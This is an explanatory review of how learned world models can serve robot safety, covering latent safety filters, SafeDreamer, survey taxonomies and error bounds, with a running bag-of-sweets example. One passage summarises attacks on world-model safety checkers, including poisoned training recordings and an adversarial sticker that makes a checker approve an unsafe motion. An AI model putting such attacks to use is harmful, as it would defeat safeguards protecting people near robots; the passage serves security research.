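# The role of world models in safety for embodied AI and robotics

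## What a world model is and where it can enter a robot's safety

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what will happen if a robot takes a given action. It takes in the current situation, usually as camera images and joint positions, and a possible action, then predicts the situation a moment later. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He et al., 2025) traces the idea to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where a learned model of the environment reduced the amount of real practice an agent needed. The survey credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with establishing the name. Engineers now build world models for embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act through a body, such as robot arms, humanoids and self-driving cars.

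World models are attractive for safety because they can predict a collision before the robot acts, and a robot cannot undo a real one. The prediction takes only computing time. But the model has learned from limited data and may be wrong, so the practical question is when anyone can rely on its prediction that an action is safe.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a task in which a real robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles off a table without spilling them. The arm can lift the bag without trouble by its open end, but the sweets pour out if it grips the closed end and pulls up sharply. An engineer can write the safety rule for collisions as a distance that must stay above zero, but nobody has a comparable formula for spills from a floppy bag whose contents the cameras cannot see.

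Once the arm has yanked the closed end upwards, it can no longer stop the sweets from falling, even though none has fallen yet. Control engineers therefore distinguish the failure set, the states in which harm has occurred (sweets on the table), from the unsafe set, which also includes the states from which the robot can no longer avoid harm. A detector that recognises only the failure set is too late to prevent harm, and finding the rest of the unsafe set requires prediction.

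### The parts of a world model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give a definition that fits most designs. In simplified notation it reads:

$$z_t = E(h_t), \qquad P(z',\, o',\, r,\, c,\, d \mid z_t,\, a_t)$$

The history $h_t$ is everything the robot has observed and done so far. The encoder $E$ compresses it into a latent state $z_t$. The model then uses $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ to assign probabilities $P$ to the next latent state $z'$, the next observation $o'$, a reward $r$, a safety cost $c$, and a signal $d$ for events such as the end of the task. Many world models predict only some of these.

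The latent state is the model's compressed internal description of the situation. In the bag experiment, it consists of 256 image patches with 384 numbers each. The model also uses the last three time steps, which matters because a single image does not show how fast the bag is moving. Compression can lose information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. The position of the sweets inside the bag could easily be such a detail.

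The transition model makes the predictions, and the system counts as a world model because those predictions depend on the robot's action. A network that generates a plausible continuation of a video regardless of the robot's action cannot help choose between a slow lift and a fast one. Li and colleagues exclude such purely generative models from their survey for this reason.

Prediction heads are small networks that read a quantity off the latent state. One head may estimate the reward, which scores progress on the task, and another the safety cost, which scores how unsafe the step is. Designers have good reason to keep the two separate, because if a spill only subtracts points from the reward, a large enough reward for lifting the bag can outweigh it. Nakamura and colleagues saw this in a simulated task where an arm had to pull a block from between two others. Despite a penalty for knocking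 over the neighbouring blocks, the trained robot sometimes toppled them while lifting the target block. For the bag, they used a classifier instead of a cost head and trained it on images hand-labelled as showing a spill or not, so it covers only the kind of harm those labels mark.

### One imagined rollout

An imagined rollout is a sequence of future states that the world model produces while the real robot does nothing. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as part of an earlier method for training robots under safety limits, and the same procedure applies to the bag.

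1. The cameras photograph the bag, with the gripper closed on its sealed end, and the encoder turns the images into a latent state $z_1$.
2. A policy, which is the function that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed, proposes to raise the gripper a little.
3. The transition model takes $z_1$ and this action and predicts $z_2$. The heads read $z_2$ and return a small reward for progress and a cost near zero.
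4. The policy proposes its next action from $z_2$, a state that no camera has seen, and the transition model predicts $z_3$.
5. The loop continues. Perhaps at $z_6$ the imagined bag tips over and the cost head returns a high number.
6. At the last step, further networks estimate the reward and cost that would follow beyond it. Software then adds up the costs along the sequence, giving later ones less weight, and compares the total with a limit.

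Huang and colleagues train their policy on 15-step rollouts. In the bag experiment, the arm made 15 decisions a second, so a rollout of that length would cover only the next second.

Rollouts stay short because from the second prediction onwards the model works from its own output, so an error in $z_2$ carries over into $z_3$ and later predictions. A planner that compares hundreds of candidate actions will also tend to pick the ones that the model rates too favourably, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn. An error that barely affects the model's average accuracy can therefore change which action the robot takes.

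For safety, the direction of an error matters more than its size. In a false-safe error, the model predicts safety but harm follows. The opposite error is a false alarm. Nakamura and colleagues measured both in a simulated driving task with a single obstacle, which was simple enough that they could compute the right answer for every state. Their monitor wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Because only about 22% of the states were unsafe, the monitor missed between 1% and 2% of the unsafe states.

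That was an easy case, since the model had trained on random driving of every kind. When the researchers removed all right turns from the training data, the monitor classified states as unsafe if only a right turn led to safety. The gap in the data made the system too cautious here, but a gap could just as easily make it not cautious enough. A model trained on data without spills, for example, has no basis for predicting one. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of data epistemic, as opposed to uncertainty that comes from chance in the world, such as how the sweets happen to tumble. Epistemic uncertainty is worst in out-of-distribution situations, which are unlike the training data. A stiff foil bag would be one if the model had trained only on soft ones.

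### Predicting in latent space or in video

Some world models predict features instead of images. A current example is RoboJEPA (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a model from Meta's research laboratory with up to 8 billion parameters. A fixed encoder turns camera images into features, and the model predicts the features of the next frame from past frames, actions and joint positions. To plan, the software encodes a photograph of the desired end state, predicts the results of many candidate action sequences, and searches for the one whose final features come closest to the goal. This was enough for a real arm to grasp, lift and place objects. However, RoboJEPA has no output head that scores safety. A plan that ends with a bag in the right place scores well even if the arm swings it dangerously on the way, so a developer who wants to penalize the swing has to add something that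 scores it.

Other world models predict the future by generating video. A current example is NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 (*Cosmos 3*, 2026), which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into images that fit the scene and the actions.

A person can watch generated video and see the sweets fall, and a policy that expects camera images can use the video directly. People can't read latent predictions, but these take much less computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one latent model from 2025 needed about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a comparable video-generating model needed about four minutes. Both are too slow to guard a moving arm. The filter in the bag experiment was fast enough because it did no search and predicted only one step ahead for the one action being considered.

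Mistakes in the two kinds of model are also hard to spot for different reasons. A latent state may have dropped the hazard without anyone noticing, while a video may look convincing but be physically wrong. Wang, Deng and colleagues list objects that vanish without cause among the common faults of generated worlds. If sweets vanished in mid-air in a video of the bag, the lift would look clean.

### Simulators and policies

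Long before world models, roboticists rehearsed actions in physics simulators, which use hand-written equations to compute the motion of hand-modelled objects. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0 is a current example. According to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), it works with the Newton physics engine to model cables, cloth and a strawberry deforming under a robot's grip.

Such a simulator has properties that learned models mostly lack. Wang, Deng and colleagues list conservation of energy and momentum, solid objects that do not pass through each other, and runs that repeat exactly. A tester can also look up where each object is in a simulator. Wang, Deng and colleagues examined 163 world-model systems, and only 6 let a user query the state or physical parameters of objects while the model runs.

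The simulated bag may still behave differently from the one on the table, because somebody has to model it and choose values for its stiffness and friction. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), says that soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately, and that making simulated images match real ones can take months. A world model avoids most of that labour by learning from recordings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that this replaces a physics simulator's explicit assumptions about the range in which that simulator is valid with assumptions about the training data and how far they generalise.

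A policy maps what the robot observes to an action, whereas a world model maps a situation and an action to a consequence. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It produces one second of arm movements at a time, but no forecast of their effects.

Recent systems blur this distinction. Cosmos 3 can predict the outcome of actions or propose actions, depending on the input and the output requested. GR00T 2, which Docca presents as a "world action model", builds on Cosmos and controls robots directly. If one network both proposes the pull and forecasts its result, a single error about the bag can corrupt both, so the forecast is a poor safety check on the proposal.

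### What "safe" covers

Safety in robotics has traditionally meant physical safety: no collisions, no falls, no excessive force on a person, and nothing dropped or spilled. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. This definition lends itself to mathematical analysis, and decades of control theory are based on it.

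They also describe semantic safety, where the harm depends on what objects are and who is present. Their examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Physical and semantic safety overlap, since a semantic mistake ends in a physical injury. Sinha and colleagues place them on a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context, and more time passes between the mistake and the harm.

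Both of these are problems for a world model. Suppose the arm lifts the bag perfectly and hands it to a toddler, who could choke on a sweet. A model trained on spills may predict every movement correctly and still not flag the danger, because nobody labelled choking as harm. Predicting the bag's motion more accurately would not help. A one-second rollout would also end before any choking occurred.

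### Four points at which a prediction can serve safety

The same forecast, "this pull will spill the sweets", can be useful at four stages of a robot's life cycle, but who acts on it differs from stage to stage.

With a training-time constraint, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize reward while keeping the safety cost predicted by the world model under a limit. If the world model wrongly rates hard pulls as harmless, the policy learns to pull hard, and it still does so on the real robot even if the world model is no longer used.

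At run time, a software filter on the robot checks each proposed action within a fraction of a second and replaces it if the prediction looks unsafe. A false-safe error lets the robot spill the sweets, while a false alarm may stop it from doing its job. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) later tested filters on the same task, and some prevented spills but also kept the robot from lifting the bag.

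In model-based evaluation, developers test a policy before release by running it inside the world model, which generates the images that the robot's cameras would have seen, and scoring what happens. This avoids endangering people and equipment, because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, testing for dangerous behaviour on real hardware is itself dangerous. But if the model misses a hazard, developers may release an unsafe policy to every robot that runs it.

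In post-hoc analysis, investigators use the model after the harm has happened. They can replay the incident with one factor changed, such as a slower lift, and see whether the sweets stay in the bag. They can also look for the moment when the outcome became unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues ran this kind of check on a recorded simulation of the three blocks. Their estimate of the unsafe set flagged step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip, but their failure classifier raised no alarm until step 28, when the blocks had fallen. An investigator would therefore look for the cause before step 14. If the model gets that moment wrong, or predicts the wrong outcome for the slower lift, the engineers repair the wrong component and leave the fault in the robot.

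## How surveys classify the safety uses of world models

Surveys rarely sort the safety uses of world models by the stage at which someone acts on the prediction. Eleven surveys and reviews from November 2024 to October 2026 cover world models, robot safety or both, and nearly every one is organised differently. For example, SafeDreamer, a 2023 method for training policies under safety limits, appears under planning in one survey, learned simulators in another and safety checkers in a third. All three choices are defensible, but a reader who looks under only one of these headings will miss much of the related work.

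### Surveys that look for faults in the model

The two earliest safety surveys cover whether world models are themselves safe, with little on using them to make robots safer. In *World Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort the models by the type of neural network they use, then look for failures they call pathologies. One model that generates traffic scenes put cars outside the drivable area. Another generated a car that broke basic traffic rules, and in a video model's output, two cars in a car park disappeared between frames.

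The researchers also placed two simulated cars at a T-junction, each driven by its own copy of an agent with a world model. The cars collided after 3.2 seconds. The researchers had searched for starting positions that would cause trouble, so the crash shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does. They concluded in 2024 that world models did not meet even the minimum safety requirements for autonomous agents, but newer models have since replaced the ones they studied.

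In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a checklist of faults in world models. For generated scenes, the faults are deformed objects, objects that appear or vanish, violations of traffic rules or physics, and failures to follow instructions. For robot control, they include collisions and bad grasps. The researchers also scored several models against these criteria.

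Their definition of a world model is unusually wide. The model has to predict the future from an observation and a "condition", which can be a written instruction instead of an action. They therefore count OpenVLA and Octo as world models for control, although both are VLAs, which are policies. A failed grasp by Octo is a policy failure and is not evidence of whether a model can forecast the effect of a grasp.

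Both surveys discuss guardrails, but mainly as something to put around the world model. Neither has a category for using the world model itself as the guardrail. A list of world model faults is still useful to anyone building such a guardrail, since a filter that relies on a model in which obstacles sometimes vanish will sometimes allow an action that causes a collision.

### General surveys have no safety category

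General surveys of world models for robots mostly classify them by how they work or what they can do, and the three schemes described here have no category for safety. Li, He and colleagues classify models by whether they serve one decision task or many, how they handle time and how they represent space. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, organise their survey around how models connect to policies, how they serve as simulators and how robotic video models have developed. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, cross three levels of capability with four kinds of law that a prediction must respect: physical, digital, social and scientific.

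*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving safety uses their own category. It ranks models at three levels. A "plausible" model preserves the structure of the scene, a "controllable" one also predicts how actions change it, and an "actionable" one produces a measurable gain in something such as planning, learning or recovery. The actionable level includes a heading for run-time verification, correction and recovery, where one would expect to find a safety filter. But recovery also covers failures that put no one in danger, such as when a robot notices it has missed a cup and tries again.

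The survey also lists the primary view of thirteen related surveys, on subjects from driving to manipulation, and safety is not the primary view of any of them. This is hardly a fault in a survey about capabilities, but it means that safety work is classified by the technique it uses. SafeDreamer limits what a policy learns, while the Veo study, in which Google DeepMind tested robot policies inside a video model, estimates how a finished policy will behave. Both appear under the heading on learned simulators for policy training and evaluation because both need a simulator.

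Their scope excludes purely reactive policies, which act without any influence from a predicted future. This rule would exclude most of the robot-control systems that Baraldi and colleagues tested.

### World models in surveys of robot safety

Surveys of robot safety, by contrast, cover little about world models, because world models are a small part of their subject. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers, from sensors and motors up to cloud services, and traces how faults and attacks move between them. Its outline lists unified world models only as a future direction.

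*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and organises them by whether the robot can perceive, reason, plan, act and, at the outermost layer, use tools and long-term memory. Each added capability brings new ways to attack the robot. The survey places safety-aware world models such as SafeDreamer in the loop between prediction and planning. A separate topic covers the use of world models to simulate hazards for training, testing and monitoring, which lets developers generate many accidents without hurting anyone. This view of world models is much more hopeful than that of Zeng and colleagues.

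Sinha and colleagues instead classify the uses by stage of the robot's life cycle, from data collection through model design, training and deployment to evaluation. Their paper is a short research agenda rather than a full survey, but it gives the clearest account of when a world model might help. During training, the model can expose a policy to failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the real world. During deployment, it can predict a hazard and steer the robot away. They cite the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues for this use, and the Veo study for evaluation.

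They also warn that generative world models struggle to predict situations missing from their training data. This applies to simulated hazards too, because the rare accidents developers most need to simulate are also the least likely to be in that data. Sinha and colleagues call generating these accidents systematically an open problem.

### Shields that an attacker can turn

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a world model as both a target of attack and a means of protection. It organises the field by the stages at which an attack can enter or take effect, from the training data to the robot's long-term memory and tools. A compromised model can also pass errors on to other systems. For example, a video model that has learned from poisoned recordings that a certain grasp is harmless can generate thousands of synthetic demonstrations of that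 grasp, which spread the error to policies that never saw the original recordings.

Their discussion of safety checkers describes four ways to attack one: falsifying the model's observations, corrupting its prediction process, changing the rule for judging outcomes, or making the model overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. In one scenario, an attacker puts a specially designed sticker near a glass door, and the robot's policy proposes driving towards an object on the other side. The sticker causes the safety model to predict three seconds without an obstacle, so the checker approves the movement. The attack leaves the policy unchanged, and the checker calculates correctly from a false observation.

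Liu and colleagues call this a predictive safety illusion, meaning a false-safe error that someone has caused on purpose. They consider a world model a stronger checker than a text filter or a list of rules because it can predict a short stretch of the future, but it also depends on more things: the estimate of the current state, the learned dynamics, the safety rules, the risk threshold and its own confidence.

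The most detailed scheme comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who classify the same material in two ways. The first is by how the system uses the predictions, and it has three modes:

- In planning with a model, a planner compares candidate actions while the robot is operating.
- In learning from imagination, imagined rollouts train a policy, which may no longer need the model afterwards.
- In model-mediated evaluation, the model tests or ranks behaviour without issuing actions itself.

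The second classification divides a decision into six stages. Data comes in, and the model forms an internal state and predicts what will follow. The system then scores its options and picks one (evaluation and planning) and carries it out (action and control). The outcome feeds back into later decisions and updates. To locate faults, Wang, Zhang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. Suppose the arm with the bag of sweets had never been trained on stiff foil bags. The model predicts a clean lift, the planner ranks the hard pull first, and the sweets end up on the floor. Although the error passed through three later stages, it counts as one failure, in the data stage. If the model had predicted the spill and the planner had still chosen the hard pull, the failure would belong to evaluation and planning. The rule does not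 always give an answer, because a spill alone rarely shows which stage failed first.

### The schemes compared

| Survey | Date | Organising principle | Where the safety uses go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Nov 2024 | Type of neural network | No category; safety means faults in the model |
| Baraldi and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Output: scenes or control | No category; safety means faults in the model |
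| Li, He and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Function, time and space | No safety category |
| Chu and colleagues | Apr 2026 | Capability level and type of law | No safety category |
| Hou and colleagues | May 2026 | Link to the policy, use as a simulator, video models | No safety category; evaluation comes under simulators |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | May 2026 | The robot's capabilities | Prediction and planning; simulation of hazards |
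| Liu and colleagues | Jul 2026 | Stages of an attack | Safety checkers, for training and run time together |
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues | Sep 2026 | Plausible, controllable, actionable | No safety category; simulators for training and evaluation, run-time verification apart |
| Sinha and colleagues | Sep 2026 | The robot's life cycle | Training, deployment and evaluation, each separately |
| Feng and colleagues | Sep 2026 | Four system layers | World models only as a future direction |
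| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Oct 2026 | Six stages, plus three modes of use | Spread over the modes; filters under action and control |

Several of these surveys use the term "life cycle", but with different meanings. Sinha and colleagues mean the life of the robot, over months or years. Liu and colleagues mean the path of an attack through a system, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues mean a cycle that can finish within a single decision. In the first survey, "evaluation" is something developers do before release, while in the other two the robot's software also does it several times a second.

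### Training on one side, evaluation on the other

None of the eleven surveys is organised around a division between constraining a policy during training and evaluating or analysing it afterwards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues come closest, contrasting learning from imagination with model-mediated evaluation. In learning from imagination, imagined rollouts provide "targets or gradients for a policy or value function". In model-mediated evaluation, the model is used to evaluate behaviour "without directly issuing actions". But they also include planning with a model, a mode that the two-way division leaves out, in which the model "remains inside the deployment-time decision loop".

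The surveys disagree about where to classify the run-time use of world models. Liu and colleagues group it with training under safety checkers, writing that safe learning methods use a model to evaluate future cost "before policy updates or action execution". Wang, Cheng and colleagues group training with evaluation and give run-time checks a separate heading. Li, Zheng and colleagues put training, testing and monitoring together under simulation. Only Sinha and colleagues treat training, testing and run-time use as three separate categories.

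These differences partly reflect the concerns of different fields. To a security researcher, a forged prediction that an action is safe is the same attack whether it misleads a learning algorithm or a filter. An engineer who builds simulators can offer the same one for training and testing. But for deciding whether to rely on a prediction, it is more useful to classify uses by who or what acts on it and how much time there is to check it. A developer can spend a week repeating a test on a real robot arm, while a filter has to act within a fraction of a second, without a person checking the prediction.

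Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a test inside a world model is useful evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests. This is one good reason to distinguish training from evaluation. If a policy learns to pull hard because its world model wrongly rates hard pulls as harmless, it will also pass a test inside that model, since the same error affects the test. A second model trained on the same recordings may not help much either.

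In practice, a test can easily become part of training. Sinha and colleagues describe red-teaming, in which testers look for a policy's weak points and then retrain it on what they find. After that, a good score on the same test is no longer much evidence that the policy is safe.

### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

In robotics, "post-hoc" can mean after an event, as when investigators replay a robot's pull to find out why it spilled the sweets. It can also mean after training, as when engineers add something around a finished policy without changing it. A latent safety filter is post-hoc only in the second sense, because it checks the actions of a finished policy and must act before the spill to be useful.

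Sinha and colleagues express both ideas in their passage on deployment. They describe guardrails as a final layer that complements safe model design, so the guardrail comes late in the robot's development. A few lines later, they want guardrails that prevent failures "rather than only detecting them after the fact". If someone calls such a guardrail post-hoc without specifying the sense, readers could think it acts too late to prevent a failure.

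Once the two senses are separated, "evaluation or post-hoc analysis" looks like more than one group. Pre-release tests and run-time filters come after training but before any harm, while incident analysis comes after both training and harm. They also need different evidence. A filter should reduce the number of spills in a trial, whereas an incident analysis should identify the true cause of a past spill, which is much harder to score.

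The term "post-training" adds to the confusion because it sounds like something done after training ends. In machine learning it means a further round of training after the first large one, often by trial and error, and it changes the policy. Hou and colleagues report that developers increasingly use world models as simulators for this purpose. A limit on predicted safety cost during post-training is therefore a training-time constraint.

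The surveys' organising schemes hardly cover the analysis of incidents after they happen. The six stages of Wang, Zhang and colleagues end with logs and updates, and an investigator could use their rule about the earliest fault. But their three modes do not include replaying an incident inside a world model with one factor changed. Such a replay would fit best under evaluation, although they describe evaluation in terms of candidate policies and test situations, not the reconstruction of past events.

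### Sorting three systems

Applying the four most relevant schemes to SafeDreamer, the latent safety filter and the Veo study shows where the categories fit. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a survey's definitions.

| System | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wang, Cheng and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | Evaluation and planning, as a defence and as an evaluation | Safety checker | Simulator for training and evaluation | Training* |
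| Latent safety filter | Action and control* | Safety checker* | Run-time verification* | Deployment guardrail |
| Veo study | Model-mediated evaluation* | Simulator, open to contamination* | Simulator for training and evaluation | Evaluation |

SafeDreamer falls into two categories however it is classified. Huang and colleagues built some versions that use the world model to search for safe actions during operation, which is planning with a model, and another that uses it only to train a policy, which is learning from imagination. In the two-way division, only the last version is fully a training-time constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also list SafeDreamer twice in their overview table, as a representative defence and as a representative evaluation. Liu and colleagues list it among thirteen safety checkers, alongside formal shields for grid worlds and rule monitors for robots that run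 on language models. Several of the thirteen involve no learned world model.

The latent safety filter operates at run time, but it does not fit neatly into any of the three modes. It does not plan in the usual sense, because it does no search. It also goes beyond evaluation, because it overrides the policy when the forecast is bad. Nakamura and colleagues first trained its safety estimate and fallback behaviour on imagined rollouts, which is learning from imagination. An error in the world model can therefore affect the filter twice, first while it learns which states are dangerous and again when it judges a live action.

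The Veo study is the easiest to classify. It counts as evaluation, a term Wang, Zhang and colleagues use for a mode of use, for one of the six stages, and for a type of research that cuts across all six. The study belongs to the mode, not the stage, because the Veo policies did not use the video model when choosing their actions.

Liu and colleagues have no defensive category for stress tests that use generated video. They discuss such video mainly as a place where contamination can enter. This concern is fair, because a corrupted video model could make an unsafe policy look ready for release.

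Wang, Zhang and colleagues sensibly handle papers that fit two categories by classifying each claim or result separately, never giving a whole paper a permanent label. SafeDreamer can then contribute one result about planning and another about training, and neither has to represent the whole system.

### How direct the evidence is, and how far it reaches

The same survey offers something more useful than another set of categories for systems: two separate questions about any result. The first is how directly the result bears on a world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence:

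- Direct evidence (E1) comes from testing the learned predictor, or its specific contribution to a decision.
- Interface evidence (E2) comes from a neighbouring component that could pass on a world model's error, such as a filter that assumes known dynamics.
- System evidence (E3) comes from a whole robot or controller, without isolating what the world model contributed.
- Background evidence (E4) supplies concepts, general mechanisms or analogies.

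A second way to classify safety uses is by the level at which researchers measure the outcome. At the model level, they check whether predictions and confidence estimates are right. At the planning level, they check whether the system uses those predictions to rank or select actions safely. At the behaviour level, they measure what happens when an agent acts, such as collisions or spills. At the operational level, they check whether the system stays safe over time, through software updates, sensor failures and recovery from faults.

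The two scales are independent, and confusing them makes weak evidence look strong. A robot that works for a week without a collision provides behaviour-level evidence, but if nobody tested its world model separately, a cautious controller or an empty room may explain the result. The simulated driving test by Nakamura and colleagues provides direct evidence, because they compared the monitor's classification of states with the right answer, but the error rates alone describe the model and not what a robot would do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues stress that the labels E1 to E4 are not grades. Their worked example is OccWorld, a driving model that predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. Its evidence is direct and reaches the planning level, because the researchers scored planned routes against recordings, but it does not show that a car would drive safely by those plans.

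To connect the model level to the planning level, they define a decision-critical error. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(M, z, A) \neq G(M', z, A) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M$ is a reference model, $M'$ is an altered or updated one, $z$ is the current latent state and $A$ is the set of candidate plans. The function $G$ returns the relations that matter for safety, such as which plans are acceptable and which is safest. If an update makes the model slightly worse at predicting the colour of the bag, the slow lift still ranks as safer than the hard pull, so the value is 0. If the update shifts the predicted position of the sweets by a centimetre and the hard pull now counts as acceptable, the value is 1, even though the average prediction error has barely changed.

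The test is limited because it needs a reference. If $M$ also predicts that hard pulls are harmless, the two models agree and the value is 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not present the value as a universal safety metric, and they ask researchers to report it with the planner, the time horizon and what actually happened.

### What a survey can and cannot show

A survey is good evidence of which problems researchers have worked on, and a careful one can also show what nobody has measured. Liu and colleagues compared the available benchmarks with their seven stages and found no reusable benchmark for two of them, the training of the model's internal representations and its imagined rollouts. They also found that, as of July 2026, no public benchmark measured how often a run-time checker predicts that an action will be safe and the action then proves unsafe. This false-safe error rate is the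 most important number for deciding whether to rely on a checker.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 163 works, a collection they describe as structured but not exhaustive. They lacked the records to report how many papers each database search returned, so readers cannot tell how much was left out. They also report a shortage of studies that follow the whole chain from prediction to consequence. Li, Zheng and colleagues draw on a much larger set, but part of it comes from work on purely digital systems that they judged relevant to robots. A large number of papers on one kind of attack may mean that the attack is dangerous, or just that it is easy to study.

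A survey cannot show that a method works. Putting SafeDreamer in a column headed "defence" records only its purpose. Readers also cannot average the results in these surveys into an overall success rate, because the robots, tasks and definitions of harm differ too much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues decline to treat raw success percentages from different domains as comparable safety evidence. The same ranking error might lower a benchmark score by a few points or cause an injury in a kitchen. Zeng and colleagues and Baraldi and colleagues did run models themselves, but these were small experiments and should be judged as such.

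Measuring the missing false-safe rate would not require new equipment. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers log the imagined rollout, the checker's decision and what the robot then did for every attempt. Researchers could then count how many approved actions ended in harm. Blocked actions are harder to assess because they have no outcome to record. Finding out how many would have been harmless requires a separate test in which the robot is allowed to carry them out, with an object in place of a person.

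## What theory can promise when the model is learned

Engineers can count the approved actions that end in harm only in the situations they have tried. A robot in somebody's kitchen will encounter others, so it would be useful to have an argument that connects the accuracy of the robot's world model to its safety. Mathematically sound arguments of this kind exist, but each assumes something about how wrong the model can be or where its data came from, and those assumptions are very hard to check for a learned model.

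### How small errors add up

Assume that at every step the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance $e$ of the true distribution. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With $e = 0.01$, if the model gives the bag of sweets a 3% chance of tipping over in the next step, the true chance is between 2% and 4%.

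To get from one step to many, imagine a real bag and a simulated bag that start in the same state, with the same policy moving both. The two distributions over the next state overlap in at least $1-e$ of their probability, so one can pair up the random outcomes in such a way that both bags land in the same state with probability at least $1-e$. While they are in the same state, the same reasoning applies to the next step. The bags therefore stay together for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. One bag can spill without the other only if they have parted, which gives

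$$|p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; He$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{model}}$ are the true and predicted probabilities of a failure within $H$ steps.

For $e = 0.01$ and a rollout of 15 steps, about one second for the arm with the bag, $He$ is 0.15. If the model predicts a 2% risk of a spill, the true risk could be as high as 17%. For 100 steps, or just under seven seconds, $He$ is 1, and every probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with the prediction. The tighter expression in the middle gives 0.14 for 15 steps and 0.63 for 100, which is still too loose to be much use for the longer forecast. To keep the gap within one percentage point over 100 steps, $e$ would have to be about 0.0001.

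Many methods add up safety costs instead of asking whether a failure occurs. They usually discount the future, so that a cost $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its full value. If $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost possible in one step, the highest possible total is $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At each step the model can put up to $e$ of the probability in the wrong place, and each such mistake can change the rest of the total by up to that maximum. Summing over all steps gives the standard bound on the difference between true and predicted cost:

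$$\frac{\gamma\, e\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.01$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 99, while the highest possible total cost is 100. A developer who has established that the model is 99% right at every step, in this demanding sense, has learned almost nothing about the total cost.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard bound is loose partly because its derivation lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They track the overlap instead and get a bound of just under 50 for the same numbers. They also construct a case that reaches this bound, which proves that it can't be improved without further assumptions. In safety terms, the model in this case predicts that the robot will never enter a harmful state, while in reality the robot has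 a 1% chance at each step of entering one that it never leaves. The predicted cost is zero and the true cost is about half the maximum. A model with small one-step errors can therefore make a clear false-safe error.

Small errors in the cost head matter less. An error of 0.01 in each predicted cost adds at most 1 to the bound of 99. But a head that misses a hazard altogether has an error of 1, and then no bound of this type helps.

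### Nobody knows e

The larger difficulty is that $e$ has to hold for every state and every action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this maximum is hard to assess in practice. Developers can measure the average error on recorded data, but that is not the maximum. The bound also grows with the square of the horizon, which the survey links to the practice of keeping rollouts short, under ten steps in some work.

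A version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the maximum with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. This is an improvement because a model used for lifting bags need not predict accurately how doors open. But measuring that average requires real transitions from those states and actions, and a safety forecast is most valuable before anyone has collected them.

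Total variation is also a harsh measure for images. If a model predicts with certainty that the bag will be in one place and it ends up a millimetre to the left, the distance is 1, the largest possible. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that ignores the static predicts the camera image badly but may still be perfect for choosing actions. They recommend measures that account for how far apart two states are, at least where states vary continuously. A robot may therefore be safe even when the bound is useless, but the case for its safety has to rest on other evidence.

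### Why searching for a safe plan makes things worse

Suppose a planner considers 100 ways of lifting the bag, each with a true spill risk of 10%. The model's risk estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 such estimates falls about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen plan will have an estimated risk of around 2.5%, although its true risk is still 10%.

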